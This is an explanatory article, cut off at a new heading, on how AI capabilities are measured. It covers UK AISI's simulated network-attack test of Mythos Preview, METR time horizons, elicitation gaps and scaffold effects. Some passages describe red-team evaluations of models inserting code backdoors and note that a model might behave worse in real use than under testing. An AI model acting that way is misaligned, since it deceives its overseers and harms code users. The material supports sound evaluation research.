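# How AI capabilities are defined by tests, and when failed predictions are blamed on poor elicitation

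## From a test score to a claim about what a model can do

In artificial intelligence, a capability is something a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. Writers define the word in several competing ways, but most claims about capabilities rest on tests. An evaluator gives a model tasks, scores the results and concludes that the model can or cannot, for example, write working software or break into a computer network. Developers and governments use such conclusions when deciding whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs.

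Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Because such a program only produces text, anyone testing it on a long task must first write its instructions, connect it to tools, decide how long it may work and choose how to mark the result. Any of these choices can change the score. The score therefore reflects both the model and the way it was tested, but people usually use it to make a claim about the model alone.

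### One evaluation from start to finish

In 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested how far Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could get in an attack on a simulated corporate network. The institute built the network, called "The Last Ones", in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the entire network. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

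A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, but a model's score also depends on how the tasks are run. Beth Barnes of METR, a research non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, says in the podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (AXRP, 2024) that a benchmark is usually just a data set. She says METR aims for something more like a protocol, which also specifies how to run the tasks and what to look out for. The *measurement protocol* is everything besides the model that determines a score: the tasks, prompts, surrounding software, tools, budget, number of attempts and scoring rule.

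The prompt is the text the model receives. Here the evaluators explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network, according to the institute's statement in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A *scaffold* is a program that feeds the model prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps its notes. When the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and puts the output into the next prompt. When the record of the work becomes too long for the model to take in at once, the scaffold has to shorten it or store it somewhere. In its guidelines on getting a model's full performance, METR (2024) asks for the best scaffold available, with at least a command line and some way of managing long tasks. The *harness* is all the software that runs the test, including the scaffold and the scoring. Usage varies, and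 Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness".

A score can also depend on how much computation the model is allowed to use. Models read and write text in *tokens*, fragments of a few characters each, and processing each token takes computation. The Decoder reports that the test used a budget of 100 million tokens and that performance was still rising at that limit, so a larger budget might well have produced a higher score. In an example protocol for testing whether models can act on their own, METR (2024) says the evaluator should allow a budget of at least twice what human labour on the task would cost.

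A model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. METR reports large differences between repeated runs, even with identical prompts and the model's randomness setting at zero. The institute gave Mythos Preview ten attempts. The model completed the whole attack in three of them and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If Mythos Preview's true success rate was 30%, the institute would have had about a one in three chance (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) of seeing no complete success in the first three attempts. If it had stopped there, it might have reported that no model could finish the attack.

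Evaluators must also decide what to score. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports that the flight is booked, when the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the same ten runs of "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview scored 30% when measured by complete attacks and 69% when measured by steps completed.

Where there are many tasks, the evaluator also needs a rule for combining them. METR's example protocol sorts tasks into levels by the time that a human expert needs, each level roughly four times as long as the one below. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds up the averages to get a total *L*, and converts it into a "horizon" in hours, *H* = 4^*L* / 60. Two of METR's invented examples show what this does:

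| Time a human needs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | 94% | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | 80% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | 10% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| Total *L* | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Horizon *H* | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours |

Agent B gets the higher score, although it fails three in ten of the tasks that take a human a few minutes. An employer who needs small jobs done reliably would prefer Agent A, but Agent B should be the greater concern for someone worried about a month-long cyberattack. From such scores, METR concluded only that if the horizon is below an hour, using or deploying the model, or scaling it up as much as fourfold, seems unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe.

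The last step is a claim about the model itself. UK AISI wrote that Mythos Preview "could execute multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks" in controlled evaluations where it was explicitly directed to do so and given network access. Without those conditions, the claim becomes "the model can attack corporate networks", which ten runs on one simulation support far less well. The same model name can also cover different versions. UK AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts per version are too few to measure the improvement precisely, though the newer version also completed a second simulated network that no model had solved before.

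Official guidance offers little help with this last step. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, puts the interpretation of results outside the scope of its best-practice document. NIST, the American standards agency, writes in its call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

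### Defining a concept by its measurement

One way to get from the score to the claim is to treat them as the same thing, so that having a capability just means scoring well under a given protocol. This is an *operational definition*, which defines a concept by the procedure used to measure it. The idea goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, whose experiments reached pressures at which every known gauge broke down, so he had to invent new ways of measuring pressure. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman held that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations".

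Bridgman's main example was length. One measures a house lot by laying a rod along it end over end and counting. To measure a moving street car the same way, one first has to board it with the rod, and much faster bodies need a different procedure. Surveyors measure a single base line with a tape, sight distant points from its two ends and calculate the other distances from the angles, assuming that light travels in straight lines. For the remotest stars, astronomers use methods such as the relation between brightness and spectral type. Bridgman concluded that these procedures define different concepts, which strictly need different names. People may keep the word "length" for all of them for convenience, as long as the procedures agree, within experimental error, wherever more than one applies.

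The standard difficulty is that if every new procedure defines a new concept, concepts multiply without end. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts, that science would fragment into countless concepts of length and temperature, with no unified account of either. Donald Gillies raised a related problem. If a measurement defines the concept, the measurement is valid by definition, so nobody can sensibly ask whether it is valid. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his formula went too far when people took it out of context, and philosophers now mostly regard the strict doctrine as untenable.

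Both objections apply to AI testing. Under a strict operational definition, each change of prompt or token budget would create a new capability, and "the model can do arithmetic" would mean something different each time. Gillies's point matters more here. An evaluator who complains that a test missed an ability assumes that the ability is more than the score on that test, so no one who accepts the strict definition can consistently make that complaint.

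Bridgman's demand for detail still holds despite these objections. He noted that physicists do not record the exact path along which they move the rod, and that they are justified in leaving it out because such variations have never affected the result. Evaluators of language models, however, have found that seemingly minor differences in how a test is run can change the score.

### What one added sentence did

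In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. When the prompt contained the question and the opening of an answer, so that the model had to produce the number at once, it got 17.7% right. In another version, the researchers added "Let's think step by step" and let the model write out its reasoning, then fed the question and reasoning back to it and asked for the final number. Accuracy rose to 78.7%.

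The model had no further training between the two scores. The extra round of writing does not explain the gain either, because the researchers got only 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 13.1% with "It's a beautiful day" in the same place. Sentences that encouraged reasoning helped by very different amounts, and "Let's think" alone reached only 57.5%. Written-out reasoning did little for small models, so the sentence cannot have supplied the arithmetic by itself; its effect also depended on something in the larger model. Nor did the sentence help on every test, since the same model's accuracy on a test of everyday common sense fell slightly, from 68.8% to 64.6%.

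The way answers were marked also affected scores. Kojima and colleagues' program took the first text in the expected format as the model's answer, and they tried more than one phrase to prompt for it. One of their puzzles asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of possible flips, so guessing should score about 50%. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 12.8% with one answer phrase and 53.8% with another. The lower score is so far below chance that the program probably often found no usable answer, so it is weak evidence of how well the model could solve the puzzle.

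By Bridgman's own standard, the two MultiArith procedures should not share a name, because their scores on the same questions differ by 61 percentage points. Yet the natural reading is that the model could solve most of these problems and the plain prompt failed to show it. Few people would say that the model had two separate arithmetical abilities.

Current leading models reason this way by default because their developers train them to work through a problem before answering. METR's 2024 guidelines list such reasoning among the minimum conditions of a proper test. The particular sentence is therefore mostly of historical interest, but the general problem still exists.

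### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

*Elicitation* is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, scaffolds, more computation or further training. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes it as work to "unlock or enhance" latent abilities after training, though unlocking an ability may not be the same as enhancing it. The techniques it lists include better prompts and tools, generating several answers and choosing the best one, and having several copies of a model criticise one another's work. The institute does this work because a skilled or malicious user may get more out of a model than a hurried evaluator did. According to research it cites, such techniques help about as much as using five to twenty times more computation in training.

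The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the score obtained and the best score that a stated set of elicitation methods would reach. Its size depends on which methods are in the set, as results on MultiArith show. The plain prompt scored 17.7%, and the best sentence that Kojima and colleagues tried reached 78.7%, a gap of 61.0 points. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) then used a program to search for a better sentence. It found a longer one, which asks for step-by-step work to make sure that the answer is right. With that sentence the same model scored 82.0%, which widened the gap to 64.3 points. Kojima and colleagues also tried eight worked examples with the reasoning written out, which reached 93.0%, for a gap of 75.3 points. The plain score stayed the same, and the gap grew because people thought of more methods to try. Nobody can measure the gap against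 every possible method, since nobody has a list of them.

METR's example protocol adds a safety margin to the measured score to account for missed ability, and METR (2024) ran preliminary experiments to estimate how large the margin should be. In an overview of its testing resources, METR acknowledges that its procedure may still underestimate a model if the evaluator overlooks a failure that was easy to fix, or overestimate it if the evaluator excuses a real failure.

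On MultiArith, somebody found a better prompt and the score went up. An evaluator who had seen only the 17.7% could have correctly blamed the prompt, but the same explanation would have been wrong for a model that really could not do the problems. When a model fails a test it was expected to pass, what evidence could show whether it lacks the ability or the test was poor?

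## Five ways to define a capability

Whether a failed test shows that a model lacks an ability depends partly on what having an ability means. Researchers use several definitions, often without saying which, and a result can settle the question under one definition but leave it open under another. The five definitions below differ mainly in how much an evaluator may vary before concluding that the ability is absent. In the formulas, *m* is a model, *S* is its score and *τ* is the threshold the score must reach.

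### The score under one protocol

The simplest definition fixes one measurement protocol *p*:

*S*(*m*, *p*) ≥ *τ*

A model has a capability if it reaches a set threshold under a specified test protocol, and otherwise lacks it. This applies Bridgman's operational definition to AI. The main advantage is that other people can check the claim by running the same test, without first agreeing on what goes on inside the model. A failed test means the model lacks the capability, unless somebody ran the test wrongly or too few times. Passing with a better prompt does not change that result, because changing the prompt changes the protocol.

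METR's best-known measure is of this kind. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. (METR's 2024 example protocol calculates its horizon differently.) They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and averaged the successful attempts to get each task's length. Then they ran each model about eight times on every task, marked each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve:

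P(success) = σ(*β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *h* and *β* are the values that best fit each model's observed successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each task in a family of *n* similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√*n*, so that large families don't dominate the result.

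For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, roughly the average given in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the curve predicts success on 65% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It crosses 80% at about 24 minutes, which fits the finding by Kwa and colleagues that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The same runs therefore support saying that the model can do two-hour tasks if the threshold is 50%, but only 24-minute tasks if it is 80%.

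The method works only if success depends on task length. METR drops a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon under three minutes at 80%, so quoting either number alone would be misleading.

Even a curve that fits well can hide differences between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and gives mixed results on the rest. It can therefore fail a particular two-hour task on every attempt without contradicting the horizon. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* describes a different problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet,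 whose estimated horizon was 59 minutes although it succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours. It solved no tasks of two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

The horizon also depends on whom METR times. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the people who maintained one of METR's own code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix the same issues. One issue, which required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor over an hour and a half. None of three models succeeded in about 30 runs. That failure is surprising if the task's length is measured by the maintainer's time, but much less so if it is measured by the contractor's.

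In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using a new set of tasks and new testing software (METR, 2026). The horizons shifted somewhat but generally stayed within the old margins of error. METR treated both sets of figures as estimates of the same thing. A strict operational definition would not allow this, because it defines a capability by the test used to measure it.

The same definition works for a single task, with *S* as the model's probability of solving it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls a task feasible for a model if that probability is clearly above zero, and out of reach if the model never succeeds in many attempts, such as 128. Zero successes in 128 attempts puts the true rate below about 2.3% (3/128) with 95% confidence. The paper treats a rate that low as effectively zero, which is reasonable if the user gets one try. But a model with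 a 2% success rate has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, so a user who can recognise a correct answer might still get one.

### The average over questions and prompts

Any one prompt is an arbitrary choice, and averaging over many prompts reduces the influence of that choice. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) say that a capability is present when average performance stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. In the notation used here:

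average of *s*(*m*, *q*, *x*) ≥ *τ*, over questions *q* drawn from *Q* and prompts *x* drawn from *X*

where *s* is the score on one question with one prompt. This suits someone deciding whether to give a model to ordinary users, who write their own prompts and will not know the one sentence that works. It also stops an evaluator from choosing an unusually good or bad prompt. A failed test means that the model does not perform well enough across the prompts in *X*. Some of those prompts may still work very well.

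Choosing *X* is difficult. The model's MultiArith scores are 17.7% with plain prompts and 78.7% with prompts that ask for step-by-step work. The average is 48.2% if *X* contains equal shares of each, and 54.3% if 60% of the prompts ask for step-by-step work. With a threshold of 50%, the model has the capability under the second mix but not the first, although only the evaluator's assumption about users has changed.

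Balasubramanian and colleagues allow for this to some extent by separating *latent* capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from *absent* ones, which need training. Steering means altering a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, while it runs. In one experiment, they recorded how a prompt for step-by-step reasoning changed the activations of Qwen1.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. They used a fitted linear map to translate that change into the activations of the 7-billion-parameter model in the same series, then added it while the smaller model ran. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 8.0% to 20.1% without further training or a step-by-step prompt. Its instruction-tuned version scored 18.2% with such a prompt.

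They think the method amplified something already in the smaller model. This is plausible, since they also found that the method's success depended on what the model had learned in its initial training. But the added signal came from a larger model, so the result is weaker evidence of an existing ability than if they had only changed the prompt.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also use "capability" and "behaviour" interchangeably, which is hard to avoid with this definition. A model that knows how to do a task but refuses under most prompts gets a low average, just like a model that cannot do it, so the average partly measures what a model tends to do.

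### The best score over a stated set of methods

Someone trying to misuse a model will use whichever prompt works best. For that case the average matters less than the maximum over a set *E* of elicitation methods:

max of *S*(*m*, *e*) ≥ *τ*, over all methods *e* in *E*

*E* might contain ten prompts, three scaffolds and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) up to a stated cost. Under this definition, the complaint that a poor test under-elicited the model has a precise meaning. It means that some method in *E*, which the evaluators did not use or used badly, would have raised the score above the threshold.

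One method that works is then enough to show that the capability is present, but to show that it is absent, the evaluator has to try every method in *E* or argue that the untried ones would not have helped. A single failed test therefore rules out very little. If *E* has no limits, no number of failed tests is enough to show that the capability is absent.

*E* also has to exclude methods that do the work for the model. A prompt that contains the finished answer would give almost any model a perfect score. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines capability as the targets a system can reach within limits on its work and its input, and calls a change of input that makes a target easier to reach "assistance". *E* needs a similar limit on input, though deciding when help amounts to giving the answer is a matter of judgement. Including eight worked examples of other problems is normal practice, but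 including a worked solution to the same problem with one number changed is much closer to cheating.

METR measures its horizons with a mix of this approach and the single protocol. Its staff first use a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold for each model and fix failures that they do not attribute to the model. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. The separation matters because if an evaluator tries many methods on the same tasks and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

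Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* starts from a different need. Redwood is a non-profit that works on AI safety, and it defines a capability as a number that upper-bounds the score a model will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. An evaluation then has four steps. In Redwood's example, the developer:

1. picks the measure, the number of backdoors (hidden security holes) that a model inserts into company code;
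2. builds programming tasks on which a model could insert them;
3. has a team prompt the model to do its worst;
4. estimates from the results how many backdoors to expect in real use.

The third step can represent two sources of danger. One is a human who modifies or prompts the model to cause harm. In this case, the testers' skill and labour are compared with those of the likely attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outmatch lone attackers but could not represent the whole open-source community. The other source is the model itself, which might behave worse in real use than in the test.

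The best score that testers obtained is a lower bound on what the model could do, since somebody might find a better method. Treating it as an upper bound for a deployment requires a further argument that nobody there will do better than the testers. On Redwood's definition, a low score therefore means that the model is safe in that setting if that argument holds. The score can also change while the model stays the same, for instance when better scaffolds appear, so Redwood suggests repeating the evaluation periodically.

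### Success when the model tries

A person who can play the piano may decline to play, or may be playing something else when asked for Chopin. Neither shows an inability. Philosophers have long analysed human abilities with a conditional: someone can do a thing if they would do it, were they to try. The *conditional analysis of model abilities* adapts this to machine learning. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions (the prompt, the scaffold and so on), it reliably succeeds whenever it tries:

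for some conditions *B*, P(success | the model tries, *B*) ≥ *r*

where *r* is the reliability required. The analysis does not require the model to have intentions. It counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, and the proposed stand-in for trying is a test of behaviour. Suppose the question is 23 + 34 and the model answers 57. The evaluator changes something that matters to the sum, such as replacing 23 with 24, and the answer should change. The evaluator also changes something that does not matter, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34", and the answer should stay at 57. A model under instructions to answer 57 to everything would get the original question right, but its answer would not change with the numbers.

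The full procedure is to run many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail this test, and compute the success rate on the rest. The discarded outputs include lucky or memorised successes, refusals, and answers to a different question. A failed run therefore counts against the model only if it was a real attempt. This fits the common view that safety training makes a model less willing to write hate speech, for example, but still able to. The procedure also gives a rule for comparing models fairly, which is that each gets the conditions that suit it best rather than one prompt that happens to suit one of them.

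This definition handles some cases badly. If a model attempts five tasks out of a hundred and solves four, its conditional success rate is 80%, but that figure leaves out the other 95 tasks. In translation, nearly any change to the input text should change the output, which makes half of the behavioural test hard to apply. And if, after training, no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, although most people would say the training had removed the ability. One possible fix is to ask whether anything the model is at all likely to do would produce the result.

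*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, distinguishes two kinds of capability. It reports tests of 12 leading models that handle both images and text, on tasks broken into steps. A model's "natural capability" is its ordinary success rate on a step, and its "intrinsic capability" is its success rate when given the correct answers to the earlier steps. On reasoning tasks, the average success rate rose from 0.41 to 0.72 with those answers, so much of what looked like bad reasoning was misreading of the picture. On spatial and temporal tasks, 72% to 75% of the errors remained.

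Whether the models can do the reasoning tasks thus depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. Someone building a product that reads pictures needs the 0.41, while someone deciding what to improve needs both numbers. Simply having the steps laid out may also explain some of the gain. When Hu and colleagues supplied *wrong* answers to the earlier steps, 10 of the 12 models still did better on reasoning tasks than with no help.

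### A trait inferred from many tests

Psychologists do not usually equate a person's mathematical ability with one exam mark. They treat the ability as a hidden quantity that affects the results of many tests, and estimate it from the pattern. *Item response theory* is the standard set of methods for doing so. Its two-parameter form gives the probability that model *m* solves task *i*:

P(*m* solves *i*) = σ(*b* × (*θ* − *a*))

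Each model has an ability *θ*, and each task has a difficulty *a* and a slope *b*. The slope measures how sharply the task separates weaker models from stronger ones. A program estimates all of these together from the results of many models on many tasks. A model has the capability if its estimated *θ* is high enough.

The METR horizon is closely related to item response theory. Kwa and colleagues replaced each task's estimated difficulty with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, and gave a slope to each model instead of each task. They could then calculate each model's horizon separately, whereas in ordinary item response theory, adding a new model to the data can change the other models' ability scores.

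The argument for defining a capability as a latent trait is that any single test is noisy. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) treats a benchmark score as the joint result of the model and the measurement protocol, plus an error term. On this view, capability is never observed directly. Using many different tests should cancel out some of the effects of protocol and error.

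If a task has a slope of 1 and its difficulty is two units below the model's ability, the formula predicts success 88% of the time, so a single failure needs no special explanation. Three failures on three such tasks would have a probability of about 0.2% if the results were independent. The evaluator would then have to lower the estimate of the model's ability or doubt that the tasks measure it.

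The second sort of doubt is about *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. It is evidence of validity if the test's results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and agree less with those of tests of different abilities. To be useful in practice, the test should also resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. *From Grind to Grasp* calls a test *sound* if every output that passes meets the real goal, and *complete* if every output that meets the goal passes.

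BERT, an early language model from Google, did well on an unsound test of whether one sentence followed from another, largely by using crude rules such as answering yes when the two shared enough words. When researchers wrote examples for which those rules gave the wrong answer, it did worse.

Li and colleagues ran into the opposite problem. After further training, their model's score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, fell by 47% in relative terms, which made it look worse at reasoning. But the model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because the training had omitted the signal that teaches a model where to stop. When they restored the signal and kept the training data the same, the score rose from 25.14 to 66.44, higher than before the further training. This repair changed the model itself, so it is a less clean test than regrading the old answers would have been.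 Even so, such a rise is hard to explain if the model had lost the ability to reason.

Combining many tests does not guarantee validity. If an evaluator runs them all with the same weak scaffold, the errors all go in the same direction instead of cancelling, and the estimate of *θ* will be too low even though the results may be consistent with each other. An evaluator who suspects poor elicitation has to change how the tests are run, because adding more tests of the same kind reveals little.

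### The five definitions applied to one model

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 tasks and sets the threshold at 50%. The model solves 30 in its default set-up, 55 with the best of three other scaffolds, and 80 after fine-tuning.

| Definition | Verdict | What the evaluator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Score under one protocol | No by default, yes with the best scaffold | Which protocol the claim refers to |
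| Average over questions and prompts | No, if the four set-ups without fine-tuning count equally | How often people use each set-up |
| Best score over a stated set | Yes, if the set includes the scaffolds | A repeat on new tasks |
| Success when the model tries | Probably yes | Which outputs were real attempts |
| Trait inferred from many tests | None yet | Task difficulties and results on other tests |

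The evaluator can judge the average without knowing the other two scaffolds' scores, because neither can exceed 55%. The average of the four set-ups is therefore at most (30 + 55 + 55 + 55) / 4 = 48.75%. If most users have the best scaffold, the verdict changes from no to yes.

The best-score verdict may be due to chance. If all three scaffolds had a true success rate of 48%, just below the threshold, and their runs were independent, the best of the three would still solve 55 or more tasks about a quarter of the time. Running the winning scaffold again on new tasks would guard against this. The fine-tuned result is well above the threshold, but it counts only if *E* includes fine-tuning and the trained model is still the same model, which is disputed.

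To apply the conditional definition, the evaluator has to read the outputs. If 40 of the 70 failures in the default set-up were refusals, the model solved 30 of the 60 tasks it attempted and just reaches 50% without any change of scaffold. Reading the outputs can also lower the success rate. If all 100 outputs with the best scaffold looked like attempts, but 12 of the 55 successes were answers memorised from training data, the rate would fall to 43 out of 88, or 49%.

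Estimating the underlying trait takes more than three percentages. If the tasks were all equally difficult and had a slope of 1, the model's ability would be 0.85 units below their difficulty based on the default score, 0.20 above it based on the scaffold score, and 1.39 above it based on the score after fine-tuning. The evaluator would have to decide which of these results to use, or add a term to the formula for the effect of the set-up and estimate that effect from models tested with more than one set-up.

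## How much the score depends on the way of testing

When an evaluator suspects that a model failed a test because of how it was tested, it helps to know how much a different method could plausibly change the score. Researchers have measured this by keeping the model fixed, changing one part of the testing method and comparing the scores. The differences range from too small to detect to 80 points out of 100.

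### Post-training

METR made an early measurement in 2024, in experiments to determine how large its safety margin should be. It put together 195 moderately easy tasks, such as small programming jobs, server repairs and questions to look up on the web, and ran several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on them. Each version used the same simple scaffold, which let the model run commands and short programs.

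The base model, which had only been through its initial training on text, solved 5% of the tasks. Developers normally then apply *post-training*, which teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. The post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%. METR then built better scaffolds for this version. The most elaborate one gave the model more tools and had it propose eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one of the eight. With this scaffold, the post-trained version solved 38%.

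Each figure had a margin of error of six points, so the last gain was not statistically significant. The 25-point gain from post-training is much clearer, and is about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold. It may still be an overestimate, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and kept some groups of tasks only after seeing that a related model could solve a few of them.

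METR tentatively concluded that evaluators should test a model only after competent post-training, and that dramatic further gains are hard to get. But it found that two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than its own simple one with the same model, so a poor scaffold can still lower a score a lot.

### Scaffolds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled test of the scaffold alone, and published the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting any data. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave 53 easier and 86 harder questions to five models, three times each, in three scaffolds:

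- ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting;
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which one copy of the model plans, another carries out the plan with tools, and a third checks the answer;
- plan-then-execute, in which the model first writes a full plan without tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

On the harder questions, the scaffold made a difference of 6 to 20 points, or up to 28 points if one leaves out runs that a software fault ended:

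| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Plan-then-execute | Gap | Gap without faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 6 |

The fault was an error code from Anthropic's service that the testing software could not handle. It ended 314 runs, all with Anthropic's models and all in the two more elaborate scaffolds. In all, 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. Leaving out the 314 runs seems fairer than marking them as wrong answers, since the models did not cause the fault. But the fault tended to occur after the software had cut earlier web addresses from the record, which happens in long runs, and long runs may come from harder questions. If so, leaving them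 out makes the elaborate scaffolds' scores too high, and the true gap for Opus is between 14 and 28 points.

The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct measures the tools as well as the scaffold. Without the faulty runs, Opus scored 84% and 82% on the two scaffolds with the same tools. The search tool could therefore account for most of Opus's 28-point difference, but both scaffolds also make the model plan first, which could account for it too. Scores on these two scaffolds differ more for the other models, by 26 points for Haiku and 11 for Gemini.

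A third problem is that Starace switched off the models' reasoning to control costs, though the original plan was to leave it on. A scaffold that requires a written plan may partly replace the missing reasoning. The gaps might be smaller with reasoning on, which is how people normally use these models.

It is not clear that scores will depend less on the scaffold as models improve. Starace had predicted that they would. Among Anthropic's models, this held on the easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds, excluding faulty runs, shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions Opus had the largest gap, and the statistical test over all the data went against the prediction. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks and also found mixed results. Stronger models varied less between harnesses when the pass mark was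 lenient (a correlation of −0.73), but not when only full credit counted (+0.16).

### Commercial coding agents

People often suspect that METR's time horizons are too low because METR tests models in its own general-purpose scaffolds. Developers sell far more polished scaffolds tuned for their own models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In February 2026, METR checked whether this mattered by testing Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and vote on them.

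To see whether the differences were more than chance, METR used the *bootstrap*. It drew many random samples from its own results and recalculated the horizons for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what one would expect if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may be slightly worse, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

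Claude Code's score was still rising at the limit of 8 million tokens, so METR also checked whether it had run out. Raising the limit to 32 million barely changed the horizon. Judging by the transcripts, the commercial products may have done no better because their makers designed them for a person who checks in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present.

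This null result does not prove that the scaffolds are equally good. METR's horizons have wide margins of error, and METR thinks that small changes to how it connected the two products could make them moderately better. Other comparisons have found that the same model scores differently in different scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, where Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also cites a public leaderboard on which a single model's score varies by up to nearly 48 points between scaffolds.

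Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They point out that most published comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once, so they cannot separate the harness's effect from ordinary variation between runs. Scores from ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, can differ by up to six points. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) and repeated runs with nothing changed.

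On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, one model's scores in all three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other on the first run. On the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, which looked statistically significant. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant, so anyone who had done only the second run would have reported an effect that was probably mostly chance.

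There were exceptions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, and 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. Liu and Han traced the first difference to a limit on the length of a single answer. When Claude Code hit its limit, it prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. Raising the limit recovered some of the lost tasks, but the improvement was not quite large enough to rule out chance.

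How well a harness fits the test can matter more than how good the harness is. *Claw-SWE-bench* (Zheng et al., 2026), which Liu and Han cite, found that one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. An evaluator who saw only the lower score could easily have blamed the model. Some of the largest differences in the literature may have the same cause, and a short check of the failed runs would often reveal it.

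### What the model can remember

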